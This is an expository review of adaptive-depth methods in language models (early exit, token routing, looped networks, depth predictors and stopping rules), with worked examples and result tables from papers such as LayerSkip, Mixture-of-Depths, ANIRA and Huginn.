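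LayerSkip needs special training because ordinary models often reach their final prediction for a token only in late layers. In one coding example, Elhoushi and colleagues found that the first version of Llama 7B needed an average of 23.45 of its 32 layers per token, so even stopping at the earliest possible layer every time would have saved only about 27% of the layers. The model needed all 32 to predict "for" at the start of a loop, which a programmer would consider easy. LayerSkip's training adds a prediction loss at early layers, and every layer uses the same output step as the final one. The training also skips layers at random, later ones more often, so that the model depends less on later layers.

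Even after this training, exiting at an early layer wasn't good enough by itself. When Llama 2 7B summarised news articles, ordinary generation produced 63 tokens per second and scored 0.079 on overlap with human summaries. Exiting every token at layer 8 raised the speed to 232 tokens per second, but the score fell to 0.012. Drafting tokens with those eight layers and checking them with the rest produced 128 tokens per second and scored 0.078. Elhoushi and colleagues reported a speedup of 1.86 times, based on average time per token.

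The check guarantees agreement with the retrained model's last layer, not with the original model. On a task of turning requests into structured commands, the ordinary model was exactly right 85.9% of the time, while the retrained model was right 82.9% of the time, whichever layer it drafted from. Retraining hurt Llama 3 8B more, lowering its final-layer score on school mathematics from 54.2% to 45.0%. Elhoushi and colleagues suggest that newer models are harder to convert because they have trained on more text, which makes their middle layers much worse at predicting tokens directly.

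### Routing with a fixed budget

In early exit, a token that leaves at layer 10 misses everything after it. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, let a token skip one layer and return for the next. Before each routed layer, a small router computes a score r for every token, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in its vector. The k tokens with the highest scores go through the layer, and the others keep their vectors unchanged:

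- selected: xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + r · f(xₗ)
- not selected: xₗ₊₁ = xₗ

Here f includes attention and the MLP, and attention covers only the selected tokens. Multiplying the layer's output by r lets training adjust the router gradually, even though each token is either in the top k or not.

The designer fixes k, the number of tokens a routed layer processes, before training. In the best version, every other layer was routed and processed only 256 of 2,048 tokens, or 12.5%, while the remaining layers processed them all. In a 24-layer model of this kind, a token passes through an average of 12 + 12 × 0.125 = 13.5 layers. Attention compares tokens in pairs, so a routed layer makes (1/8)² = 1/64 of the usual comparisons.

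Raposo and colleagues compared these models with ordinary transformers trained with the same total FLOPs. At the smallest budget, the best ordinary transformer had 220 million parameters. A routed model of the same size predicted text slightly better and ran its training steps more than 60% faster. Part of the improvement in prediction comes from additional training, because each step uses fewer FLOPs and the budget therefore allows more steps. The router's choices also matter, since selecting tokens at random gave drastically worse results than either model.

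Ranking tokens causes a problem when the model generates text, because a token's rank can depend on tokens that haven't been generated yet. Suppose five tokens have scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8, and the layer selects the two highest. During training, it selects the first and the fifth. During generation, the model reaches the third token before the fourth and fifth exist, when 0.7 is still the second-highest score.

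Raposo and colleagues tried two solutions. The first adds a loss that pushes the scores of selected tokens above 0.5 and the rest below it, so that the model can compare each score with 0.5 instead of with later scores. This worsened the main training objective by about 0.2 to 0.3%. The second trains a small separate network to predict whether a token would be in the top k, which doesn't affect the main objective. The predictions soon became at least 97% accurate, and using them during generation reduced quality only slightly.

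Later tokens also can't attend to a token at a layer it skips, as when A is left out in the two-token example. The model trains under this restriction from the start, so it can learn to send a token through a layer because later tokens will need it, even if the token's own next-word prediction is easy. The number of layers a token uses is therefore an imperfect measure of its difficulty. In a preliminary analysis, tokens that used more layers tended to have more uncertain predictions, but this doesn't show that the extra layers improved those predictions.

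Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, introduce a design that skips layers without a learned router. It limits how far each layer can change the direction of the residual stream, so the model can estimate a layer's effect on a token before running it and skip the layer if the effect would be small. Models that skipped about 20 to 25% of layers matched full-depth models trained with the same total computation, because the computation they saved went to training on more text. Figliolia and Millidge report that their rule also clearly outperformed the earlier kind of routing, especially when models skipped more layers.

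### Routing tokens through loops

Mixture-of-Recursions applies the same idea to a looped network. In its main version, only tokens selected for one loop can be selected for the next, so the group shrinks with each loop. With three loops, all tokens go through the first, two-thirds through the second and one-third through the third, an average of two loops per token. As in early exit, a token that drops out can't return, but the budget fixes how many drop out.

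Each loop stores keys and values only for the tokens that reach it. With three loops, the cache is (1 + 2/3 + 1/3) / 3 = 2/3 of its full size. In another version, every token stores its keys and values at the first loop and all later loops reuse them. This cuts the cache to one-third and keeps every earlier token visible, but predictions were slightly worse.

Bae and colleagues compared these models with an ordinary transformer and with looped models that ran every loop on every token. The two-loop results show both what routing saves and what more training data adds:

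| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOPs (10¹⁸) | Loss | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 315 million | 20 billion | 16.5 | 2.782 | 42.3% |
| Two loops for every token | 167 million | 20 billion | 16.5 | 2.808 | 42.6% |
| Routed, up to two loops | 167 million | 20 billion | 12.3 | 2.775 | 42.9% |
| Routed, up to two loops | 167 million | 27 billion | 16.5 | 2.751 | 43.1% |

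Trained on the same text, the routed model used 25% fewer FLOPs than the fixed two-loop model and predicted text better. It is surprising that removing half the second-loop computation would help, so some of the gain probably comes from other differences. The router's score also scales each update, and attention in the second loop covers only the selected tokens. The comparison doesn't separate these effects from the benefit of giving extra loops to the right tokens.

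The advantage over an ordinary transformer was less consistent with more loops. With up to three loops, the routed model had a loss of 2.793 at equal FLOPs, slightly worse than the ordinary transformer's, although it had trained on 30 billion tokens. But this model had 118 million parameters, and at larger sizes routed models matched or beat ordinary ones in many of the comparisons.

Bae and colleagues also tried assigning each token its number of loops at the start. This doesn't require information from future tokens, but the router tended to send too many tokens to the same depth, and an extra loss to balance the load only partly fixed this. Average accuracy with three loops was 40.0%, compared with 42.6% for selection at each loop.

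### A threshold or a budget

Suppose a four-layer model processes two texts of 100 tokens each. In the first text, 90 tokens need one layer and 10 need all four. In the second, 10 need one layer and 90 need all four. With an ideal threshold, the model would perform 90 × 1 + 10 × 4 = 130 layer applications on the first text and 10 × 1 + 90 × 4 = 370 on the second.

Now suppose a router sends all 100 tokens of each text through the first layer and 50 through each of the other three. Each text then gets 100 + 3 × 50 = 250 layer applications, for the same total of 500 as with the threshold. But even perfect routing would run 40 tokens of the easy text through layers they don't need, and stop 40 tokens of the hard text too early. With a fixed budget, the router can choose which tokens in a text get more computation, but it can't give a hard text more than an easy one.

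With a budget, the size of every calculation is known before the text arrives, which suits graphics processors and makes memory easier to plan. With a threshold, one token may need two layers while another in the same batch needs thirty, and part of the processor may sit idle. Looped networks can reduce this waste because tokens at different loops use the same weights and can share a batch. Bae and colleagues combined such batching with routing and generated text up to 2.06 times as fast as an ordinary transformer, with slightly lower accuracy.

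The two approaches can also overlap. MSDNet lets each image use a different amount of computation, but its thresholds are chosen to meet a target average over many images. A Mixture-of-Depths model has a strict budget during training, but during generation it compares each score with 0.5, so the share of a text's tokens that go through a layer can differ from 12.5%.

Both approaches save computation only if they actually prevent layers from running. Li, Shang and Luo (2026), in *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference*, trained models with gates that scaled each layer's update by a different amount for each token but never skipped a layer. These models were 30.8% slower than the same design without gates. Varying the gate values between inputs also contributed little. When Li and colleagues replaced them with one fixed average per layer, the models kept about 99% of their advantage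 over using a single average for all layers.

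## Can the right depth be predicted before the computation runs?

A halting gate decides after every loop whether to continue, so nobody knows an input's depth until the computation stops. A *depth predictor* chooses the exit before most of the layers run, using only the input or the vectors from the first layer or two. A server could then group inputs of equal depth before starting them, and the model, unlike CALM, wouldn't have to compute a confidence score after every layer.

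The predictor must use much less compute than the layers it might save. With no limit on its size, it could run the whole network and find the layer where the answer settled. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (Moosa, Lohit and colleagues, 2026) makes this limit an explicit condition of its experiments. The useful question is whether a small network can predict how much computation a problem needs without carrying it out.

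### Problems that show their depth and problems that hide it

The expression (3 + 4) × (2 + 6) − 5 has four operations. The brackets show that the two additions can happen at the same time, so three rounds are enough. We can work this out without knowing that the value is 51, and in this example finding the depth is much easier than finding the answer.

Suppose a shuffled list of links describes 50 points arranged in a ring. The question "Which point comes four steps after P?" includes the number of steps to trace, but "How many steps lead from P to Q?" doesn't, because that number is the answer. The doubling method from the theory of reachability makes prediction a little easier, since the number of rounds depends only on the rough size of the distance. But predicting the number of rounds still requires knowing whether Q is about three steps away or about thirty, which can't be determined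 from the list without tracing the links.

An input's surface features can also be misleading. An expression that multiplies zero by a bracket containing 14 operations equals zero whatever is in the bracket, so its length gives only an upper limit on the work needed. Depth is therefore easier to predict than the answer only when surface features show how difficult the input is, and it isn't obvious how often they do in ordinary language.

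### Can a network learn which inputs are difficult?

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Hash-Based Early Exiting Approach For Language Understanding and Generation*, tested whether the language model BERT can learn to predict how difficult an input is. They used SNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. To measure difficulty for people, they took 1,119 pairs on which the human annotators had reached no majority and 1,119 on which a majority had agreed. After training on 1,238 of these pairs, BERT correctly identified which kind a pair was for only about 60% of the remaining 1,000, compared with 50% for guessing.

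How difficult an input is for the network matters more for early exit. Sun and colleagues attached a classifier to each of the 12 layers of another BERT and recorded which layers classified each pair correctly. They then trained several models to predict this for new pairs, using 8,000 pairs for training and 1,842 for testing. They compared these models with a baseline that always predicted the most common outcome at each layer.

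The serious mistake in early exit is to stop at a layer whose answer is wrong, so the important measure is how well a predictor recognises these layers. The baseline found 36.7% of them, and the best predictor, a full BERT, found 49.9%. For both, about 61% of the layers flagged as wrong really were wrong. The BERT had therefore learned something about difficulty, but it still missed half of the wrong layers. It would also be useless in practice, because running one BERT to choose an exit from another saves no computation. Predictors that needed less computation did worse, including a linear classifier that took the vectors at each layer as input during the computation.

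Sun and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't prove that difficulty is unlearnable. The training sets were small, and some of the errors were probably unpredictable accidents of a single training run.

### Giving every word a fixed layer

Earlier models with trained exit predictors worked well even though difficulty seems hard to predict. Sun and colleagues suggested that consistency explains this. If similar inputs exit at the same layer in training and in use, each layer is trained on the kind of inputs it will later handle, whether or not the choice of layer reflects difficulty.

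To test this, they replaced the predictor with a hash function, a fixed table that assigns every word in the vocabulary to an exit layer. They call the method HashEE. When a word reaches its layer, the model copies its vector upward, as CALM does. This table compares three ways of filling the hash table for a 12-layer model. The scores are for sentiment (SST-2), SNLI and recognising paraphrases (MRPC), and the speedup is the reduction in FLOPs relative to BERT:

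| How words get their layers | Speedup | SST-2 | SNLI | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, with a different table in training and in use | 1.6× | 85.7 | 89.6 | 86.6 |
| At random, with the same table throughout | 1.5× | 86.5 | 90.2 | 87.4 |
| By frequency, common words first | 2.8× | 85.6 | 89.8 | 84.4 |

Keeping the same random table improved the scores by 0.6 to 0.8 points, which supports the consistency explanation. Sorting by frequency saves more computation because each layer receives an equal share of the vocabulary, and the few thousand most common words make up most of any text. With a six-layer model, the frequency table scored 85.5 on sentiment at a 4.8x speedup, while a trained exit predictor on the same kind of model scored 72.6 at 4.4x.

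Using the wrong table, which scrambled every word's depth between training and use, lowered the score by less than a point. The exact depth of a word therefore barely matters on these tasks, which makes them a weak test of any depth predictor. HashEE also ignores context, so the word "not" exits at the same layer in "not bad" as in a sentence with three negations.

*Faster Depth-Adaptive Transformers* (2020) had already tried two ways of estimating each word's depth in advance, and the results show how arbitrary such estimates can be. One used the statistical link between a word and the label, and tended to give fewer layers to opinion words in film reviews. The other used how well a model could reconstruct a word, and tended to skip common words such as "and".

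### Deciding once or after every layer

Elbayad, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Depth-Adaptive Transformer*, compared one-shot and stepwise decisions in machine translation. Their model reads the source sentence with an ordinary encoder, then writes the translation with a decoder of six blocks, each with its own output classifier. They tried three kinds of decision:

- one exit for the whole translation, chosen from the average of the encoder's vectors
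- one exit for each token, chosen after the first decoder block
- a choice to stop or continue after every block

The training targets came from an oracle. For each token, it picked the block n with the highest value of

log pₙ − λn,

where pₙ is the probability that block n gave the correct token and λ is a charge for each block. Suppose the log probabilities after the six blocks are −2.00, −0.90, −0.60, −0.55, −0.54 and −0.54, and λ is 0.1. After the charge they become −2.10, −1.10, −0.90, −0.95, −1.04 and −1.14, so the target is block 3. Block 5 was slightly better, but not by enough to pay for two more blocks.

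When each token had its own exit, deciding after every block whether to stop gave a better trade-off between speed and translation quality than choosing the exit once, after the first block. This is expected, because later decisions can use what the earlier blocks have computed.

The benefit of choosing exits well was again limited, since much of the saving came from training every block to give usable answers. The adaptive models could match a standard six-block transformer with less than a quarter of the decoder layers, but the same model could match it with half the layers by always exiting at block 3. On the validation set, exiting at a random block for each token scored 35.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, compared with 35.8 for always exiting at block 3 and 36.2 for always exiting at block 6.

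### Early and online deciders on controlled tasks

Moosa and colleagues compared the two kinds of decision on tasks with a known number of required steps, which sentiment and translation tasks lack. For the comparison they built ANIRA, a looped transformer with one ordinary layer at the start, a block that repeats up to D times, and one ordinary layer at the end. Each token has its own number of loops. When a token stops looping, its vector stays fixed and later tokens can still attend to it.

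The two versions differ only in when they choose the depth. The early decider reads a token's vector after the first layer and gives a probability for each depth from 1 to D, and the model uses the most likely depth. The online decider runs after each loop, like Ouro's halting gate, with an exit threshold of 50%. Both deciders are small networks with about 8% of the model's parameters. Both versions were trained with the same loss, which adds a PonderNet-style penalty for departing from a prior that usually favours fewer loops. Nothing in training indicated how difficult an input was.

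In principle, the online decider is at least as capable as the early one, because it can make any decision the early one could by ignoring what happens in the loops. A small early decider can't predict results that the loops haven't computed yet.

In the arithmetic task, the model had to evaluate expressions with 3 to 16 operators, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. In the graph task, the input listed which items depended on which others, and the model had to write out everything a given item depended on, with prerequisites first. These graphs had 3 to 30 nodes. On both tasks, both deciders used more loops for larger problems. Average accuracy was about 94% on arithmetic and 100% on graphs, and the online decider reached it with fewer loops. Depth also rose with the number of steps in a version of the ring question that states this number.

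These results show that a network can learn to match depth to difficulty without labels for difficulty. They don't show that the two deciders go by the same signs. For the graph task, Moosa and colleagues used linear regression to relate the depth of each answer token to features of the node it named, comparing only graphs of the same size. A coefficient of +0.3 means that one more unit of the feature went with 0.3 more loops:

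| Feature | Early decider | Online decider |
|---|---|---|
| Number of other nodes in the answer that depend directly on this one | +0.134 | +0.168 |
| Number of levels the search descends to reach this node | −0.005 | +0.302 |
| Number of nodes ready to be written next | +0.047 | +0.171 |
| Number of further nodes that become ready once this one is written | −0.079 | −0.286 |

Counting how often a node appears in the list of links gives the first feature, while the other three depend on how far the search has progressed. The early decider's depths correlated mostly with graph size and the first feature, and hardly at all with the state of the search. The online decider's depths correlated with all four features. These results show the difference between visible and hidden difficulty inside trained networks, but they are correlational and don't establish which features either decider computes.

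An early decider can still pick up more than the length of the input. In the arithmetic task, the expressions put each operator before its two operands, so "+ × 2 3 4" means 2 × 3 + 4. Moosa and colleagues found that the model was already working out partial results while reading the question. When an operator came straight after a completed subexpression, the early decider's depth was roughly

4.1 + 0.63s + 0.26d,

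where s is the number of operators in the part just completed and d is the number of operators still waiting for operands. With s = 4 and d = 2, this gives about 7 loops, compared with a single loop for the operator that opens the expression. The formula and similar ones for other tokens explain about 63% of the variation in depth. The first layer only has to keep track of which symbols are complete, which is much easier than evaluating them.

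On strings from an artificial grammar, however, the early decider's depths tracked difficulty more closely than the online decider's. Moosa and colleagues measured difficulty by the additions and multiplications a parser performed at each token. The correlations with depth were about 0.62 to 0.65 for the early decider and only 0.46 to 0.49 for the online decider, so using fewer loops doesn't necessarily mean tracking difficulty more closely.

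### More depth for larger problems, but wrong answers

A model can choose a plausible depth and still get the answer wrong. Moosa and colleagues also trained ANIRA on CLRS-Text, a set of textbook algorithms such as sorting and finding shortest paths, with only some input sizes in the training data. On sizes it hadn't seen, its accuracy dropped sharply, although the number of loops still tracked problem size. Accuracy dropped even when the new size lay between two training sizes. The model had apparently learned separate solutions for particular sizes instead of one general algorithm.

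Both versions of ANIRA also failed on arithmetic expressions with more than 16 operators, as did a looped model with fixed depth and an ordinary transformer. The online version's performance declined somewhat more gradually.

### Harder word problems got no more depth

For natural language, Moosa and colleagues added the deciders to a version of Llama that loops up to eight times, and trained it further on about five billion tokens of mathematical text. They tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics questions built from templates. Two harder versions, P1 and P2, add one and two clauses to each question.

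| Version | Eight loops: accuracy | Early decider: accuracy | Loops | Online decider: accuracy | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 46.3% | 45.7% | 6.06 | 43.7% | 4.11 |
| P1 | 23.5% | 24.1% | 6.00 | 23.0% | 4.11 |
| P2 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.98 | 5.1% | 4.00 |

Accuracy fell from almost half to about one in twenty, while the average depth stayed the same or fell slightly. The results from the controlled tasks therefore don't carry over in any simple way. This may be partly because the figures average over every answer token, as in some of the studies of ordinary language models. These deciders may also have learned little more than a typical depth. A model that always ran four or six loops would have tested this, but the comparison includes only the eight-loop model. On P2, where nearly every answer was wrong at full depth, extra loops may have been of little use.

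### Searching for the best path through the layers

Another line of research leaves an existing language model's weights unchanged and searches for a better sequence of layers for each input. In *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2025) call such a sequence a chain of layers, or CoLa. Their search starts from the normal sequence, tries edits such as skipping two layers or repeating a block of three, runs the model, and checks its answer against the correct one. It then tries variations on the sequences that did well, penalizing longer ones, for up to 200 runs per question.

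The search found a shorter path that was also correct for more than 75% of the questions that a model had already answered correctly, and a path that gave the right answer for more than 60% of those it had got wrong. The corrected questions tended to have shorter paths than the ones that were right from the start, so the paths, if they are evidence about depth at all, don't suggest that the errors came from too few layers.

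The scores on multiple-choice questions look too good. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the six models began with accuracies between 24.8% (about the level of guessing among four options) and 76.0%. After the search, all six scored exactly 95.8%. Eleven independent random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 95.8% of the time (1 − 0.75¹¹), and the search could make far more attempts than that.

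Mathematics questions with open answers are harder to guess correctly. On the hardest of DART-Math's five levels, the search raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 12.4% to 47.8%. But identifying a good path requires the correct answer, so the search can't be used to answer new questions.

### From searched paths to predicted ones

In a follow-up paper, *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) trained a predictor on the paths that the search found. In their method, called PoLar, a small separate language model first processes the question. The predictor, which has about 2.1 million parameters, then divides the main model's layers into short segments and marks each one to skip, keep or repeat before any of those layers run. In a 24-layer model, these two steps together took about as long as running a quarter of one layer.

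Prediction takes little enough compute to be practical, but the predictor clearly recovered only a small part of the improvement that the search had found. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the search improved accuracy on the five levels of DART-Math by 32 to 47 points, while the predictor's single best path improved it by 0.8 to 3.5 points over the normal layer order. These gains can't be compared exactly because they start from different baselines (37.7% and 51.1% on the easiest level). The predicted depths varied very little. The 24-layer model ran an average of 23.30 layers on the easiest level and 23.76 on the hardest.

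*Dr.LLM* (Heakl, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) instead places a small router before each layer. While the model reads the prompt, each router uses averages of the current vectors to choose whether to skip its layer, run it once or run it twice. These choices stay fixed while the model writes its answer. The routers were trained on 4,000 paths from an offline search. Only 7.6% of the decisions in these paths were to skip a layer and 2.3% to repeat one, so a router that always ran its layer once would be right about 90% of the time. The trained routers were right 96.8% of the time, but they reached only 61% on a score that weights the three choices equally. Most of their mistakes were to run a layer once when the search had skipped or repeated it.

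On the kinds of question used in training, Dr.LLM improved accuracy by an average of 2.25 points and saved five layers per question. The saving may be small, because layers are counted across all generated tokens and can total several hundred per question. On eight other tests, accuracy fell by an average of 0.85 points.

*Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-Time Versatility of LLMs* (Štefánik, Kadlčík et al., 2026) cites another result from Dr.LLM. Accuracy fell by four to nine points when the routers received the vectors from the first layer instead of the current ones. As in the translation and graph experiments, decisions made from shallow vectors were worse than those that could use the computation so far.

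The path may not need to depend on the individual question. In *MACRO*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) learned one path for each task and used it for every question in that task. They report outperforming Dr.LLM by 7.2%, but their paths can also include an operation that Dr.LLM lacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing one path per task.

### Hindsight selection on MMLU

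Štefánik and colleagues measured the gap between the best possible choice and a practical one. They gave seven language models 980 questions from 49 subjects of MMLU and let each model answer in three ways: with the normal order of layers, with an altered path, and with a written chain of thought. A search chose the altered path for each subject by using ten example questions with known answers. The table gives the average accuracy over the seven models, along with the results for two trained routing methods:

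| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dr.LLM routers | 62.3% |
| Normal order of layers | 66.0% |
| PoLar predictor | 66.0% |
| Chain of thought | 69.2% |
| Best practical rule | 71.2% |
| Best of the three answers for each subject, in hindsight | 74.2% |
| Best of the three answers for each question, in hindsight | 81.6% |

The PoLar predictor had learned to leave the layers almost as they were. Štefánik and colleagues trained both methods on just 490 example questions, which makes this a harsh test. But the methods also failed to improve on the normal layer order when trained on the data from their own papers. Li and colleagues also found that Dr.LLM made a Llama model worse on four of the five DART-Math levels. So far, routers have looked better in the papers that introduce them than in later comparisons.

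The 10.4-point gap between the best practical rule and picking the best of the three answers to each question overstates what better depth prediction could add, because one of those answers comes from a chain of thought, which adds tokens rather than layers. The practical rule keeps the chain-of-thought answer unless the model is more confident in another answer by a set margin. It has to compute all three answers first, so it doesn't predict depth in advance.

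Choosing a path through the layers in advance worked well in one case. On a multiple-choice version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles written out as text, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 27.1% with its normal layers. A path chosen using each puzzle's own two or three solved examples raised the score to 42.9%, and a vote among several such paths raised it to 54.0%. But the same method lowered the score of a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, from 73.3% to 69.9%. Štefánik and colleagues conclude that the method helps only when a model can learn from the examples but still makes mistakes with its layers in their normal order.

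### Why hindsight overstates what a predictor could do

Suppose a question is too hard for a 32-layer model, so each layer's prediction is an independent random guess among four options. An oracle that picks the earliest layer with a correct prediction will stop at layer 4 on average. It will count the question as solved and treat that layer as the depth the question needed, although the model only guessed. Predictions from neighbouring layers are usually similar, so the effect is smaller in a real network, but it always makes the oracle look more accurate and faster than any predictor could be.

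The same happens when the oracle chooses among different paths. If each of three paths has an independent 50% chance of being right, at least one is right 87.5% of the time. A predictor still can't do better than 50%, because nothing in the question shows which path will be right. The gap widens with more paths. Štefánik and colleagues ran an oracle over 11 paths on models saved at different stages of training, and it scored lower than 11 independent paths of the same accuracy would have. Its high score was therefore not evidence that different questions needed different paths.

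To estimate how much of the oracle's gain was due to luck, they sampled every answer a second time and counted a path only if it was right both times. This lowered the oracle's score by 16 to 26 points for models in pretraining and by 4 to 10 points for models further trained as assistants. The oracle still scored 6 to 24 points above the normal order, so some paths do reliably help on some questions.

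A second sample can't rule out every lucky answer, however, because a path that leads the model to choose option B for a bad reason will often lead it to B again. Changing the order of the options is a stricter test, and on ARC-AGI, two-thirds of the paths that the search had accepted failed it.

Even if a path through the layers works reliably, it may be impossible to choose in advance. If the question is how many steps lead from P to Q, an oracle that already has the answer can give the right depth immediately, but a predictor has to trace the links between P and Q first.

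## How can a network tell, partway through, that it should stop?

The results of the layers that have already run can help determine whether to run more. For instance, the current prediction may be confident or may have stopped changing. Researchers turn such observations into a number called a *stopping signal* and end the computation when it crosses a threshold. Most of these signals need no training, so a user can add them to a trained network if its intermediate predictions are usable.

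### Confidence and change

Let pₜ(k) be the probability of answer k after layer or loop t, and let hₜ be the network's internal vector at that point, which researchers call the hidden state. These are the usual signals, where ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector:

| Signal | Formula | Stop when it is |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | largest pₜ(k) | high |
| Entropy | −Σ pₜ(k) log pₜ(k) | low |
| Margin | top answer's score minus the runner-up's | high |
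| Agreement | number of layers in a row with the same top answer | high |
| KL divergence | Σ pₜ(k) log [pₜ(k) / pₜ₋₁(k)] | low |
| Movement | ‖hₜ − hₜ₋₁‖ | low |

Top probability, entropy and margin all measure confidence, but they can disagree. Suppose the top answer has a probability of 0.50. If one rival has 0.49 and another has 0.01, the margin in probability is 0.01 and the entropy is 0.74. If fifty rivals have 0.01 each, the margin rises to 0.49, which suggests more confidence, but the entropy rises to 2.65, which suggests less.

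Agreement, KL divergence and movement measure change between layers, so they need at least two layers and usually require one extra layer to confirm that nothing has changed. Suppose a looped model gets two prompts, one asking whether 391 is divisible by 17 (it is) and the other reading "The fair coin landed on".

| | Loop 1 | Loop 2 | Loop 3 | Loop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division: probability of "yes" | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
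| Division: KL divergence | | 0.138 | 0.153 | 0 |
| Coin: probability of "heads" | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Coin: KL divergence | | 0.0032 | 0.0002 | 0 |

A rule that stops once the top probability reaches 0.95 stops at loop 3 on the division question but runs the coin prompt to the maximum depth, however large that is. A rule that stops when the KL divergence falls below 0.0005 stops at loop 3 on the coin prompt and at loop 4 on the division question. As with "My name is", low confidence on the coin prompt is not a reason to run more loops.

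### Huginn's stopping rule

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) applied this KL rule to Huginn, a looped language model they had trained with a random number of loops for each text and no halting gate. When the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of two successive loops falls below 0.0005, the model outputs the token and moves on to the next.

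When the rule was tested on the first 50 questions from several MMLU subjects, asked as in a chat, Huginn stopped earlier on high school mathematics than on moral scenarios, which took 3.5 more loops per token on average. Huginn scores only 31% on MMLU as a whole, where guessing scores 25%, so the loop counts show how long its predictions took to settle, not how long it took to find a good answer. They therefore don't show that moral questions need more depth. Written mathematics may also contain more symbols that are easy to predict, which could lead Huginn to stop earlier.

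The rule seemed to do little harm in conversation. On MT-Bench, which grades chat replies out of 10, Huginn scored 5.56 with the rule and 5.63 without it. The standard error was about 0.39, though, so this test could easily have missed a small loss. School mathematics (GSM8K) was more revealing. For this test, Geiping and colleagues used a version of Huginn made by averaging several saved copies:

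| Stopping rule | Threshold | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.6% |
| Change in entropy | 0.0001 | 46.2% |
| Change in entropy | 0.001 | 41.6% |
| Movement of the hidden state | 0.03 | 46.1% |
| KL divergence | 0.00001 | 45.9% |
| KL divergence | 0.0005 | 44.4% |
| Agreement | 10 loops | 41.9% |
| Agreement | 5 loops | 26.5% |

The comparison doesn't include the number of loops each rule used, so it can't show which rule is the most efficient. It does show that stopping when successive loops agree on the top token is risky. Even waiting for five loops in a row to agree lowered the model's score by 20 points. The top token can stay the same while the probabilities beneath it are still moving towards a different answer.

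Geiping and colleagues also reduced the number of loops without changing the stopping rule. Huginn normally starts each token from a random state. Starting from the previous token's final state instead saved one or two loops on average, with about the same accuracy on GSM8K.

### Measuring how the movement changes

KL divergence takes a fair amount of compute because, like CALM's confidence score, it needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary, whereas measuring movement needs only the hidden state. But hidden states don't always settle. Geiping and colleagues found that some tokens' states in Huginn orbit and others drift steadily in one direction. A movement rule may never stop on these tokens.

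Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, therefore proposed a second-order signal, which they call acceleration. If Δₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁ is the latest step, the acceleration is

aₜ = ‖Δₜ − Δₜ₋₁‖,

and the model stops when this is below a threshold twice in a row. If a state moves 3 units east and then 3 units north, its movement is 3 both times and its acceleration is √18, or about 4.2. If it moves 3 units east twice, its acceleration is zero.

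One test of the signal used a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2, with separate loops over layer 4, layers 5 and 6 together, and layer 7. Within each loop, the steps shrank quickly over the first five to ten repetitions. Loosening the acceleration rule's threshold from 0.00001 to 0.01 cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds, with almost no loss in prediction quality. The KL rule also preserved quality but was slower. The movement rule was fast, but its predictions got worse at thresholds above 0.001.

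The second-order signal itself may not explain this advantage. Pappone and colleagues found that in later stages of training, the cosine of the angle between successive steps settled at about 0.5 to 0.65. If two steps have the same length s and the cosine is c, the acceleration is s√(2 − 2c), or between 0.84s and s. Acceleration is then almost the same quantity as movement, and it doesn't fall to zero on a steady orbit either. Part of the difference may come from requiring two low values in a row, which the paper describes only for acceleration. The movement rule also kept its quality at stricter thresholds. If a token's state drifted steadily in one direction, an acceleration rule would stop while the state was still moving.

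### Weighing the gain against the cost

Confidence and change are both indirect evidence about what matters, which is whether more layers would improve the answer enough to be worth running. Qi (2025), in *Optimal Depth of Neural Networks*, writes this as an optimal stopping problem, a standard type of problem in probability theory. Stopping after layer l earns a reward of

Yₗ = g(hₗ) − c · l,

where g measures the quality of the prediction and c is the price of a layer. The best achievable value from layer l onwards, Uₗ, comes from working backwards. At the last layer there is nothing left to decide, so U_L = Y_L. At every earlier layer,

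Uₗ = max(Yₗ, expected value of Uₗ₊₁),

where the expectation uses only what is known at layer l. The network should stop at the first layer where Yₗ is at least as large as the expected value of continuing.

For the coin, accuracy is 0.50 at every depth and each further step only adds to the cost, so the network should stop after the first step. Now suppose that accuracy on some kind of input is 0.60 after one step, 0.60 after two and 0.95 after three, and that each step costs 0.05:

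| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Reward for stopping here (Y) | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Best value from here on (U) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A rule that looks only one step ahead compares 0.55 with 0.50 and stops immediately. Working backwards shows that continuing to step 3 raises the reward from 0.55 to 0.80. Ouro's gate has the same weakness, because its training target accounts for only the next loop.

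Such plateaus occur in practice. Huginn's accuracy on MMLU is 23.6% with one loop, 23.4% with four, 25.3% with eight and 31.3% with 16. Accuracy stays close to chance for the first eight loops, so a rule that required visible progress to continue would stop the network before it improved. However, looking ahead is useful only up to a point. From 0.60, accuracy can rise by at most 0.40, so with a penalty of 0.05 per step, eight or more further steps can never produce a net gain.

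The equations don't specify how to estimate the value of continuing without running the layers that the rule is meant to skip. A practical rule has to group inputs that look alike, for example those with the same top probability, and use the average gain within each group. The designer also has to choose the computation penalty c, like the time penalty in ACT.

### Why calibrated confidence is not enough

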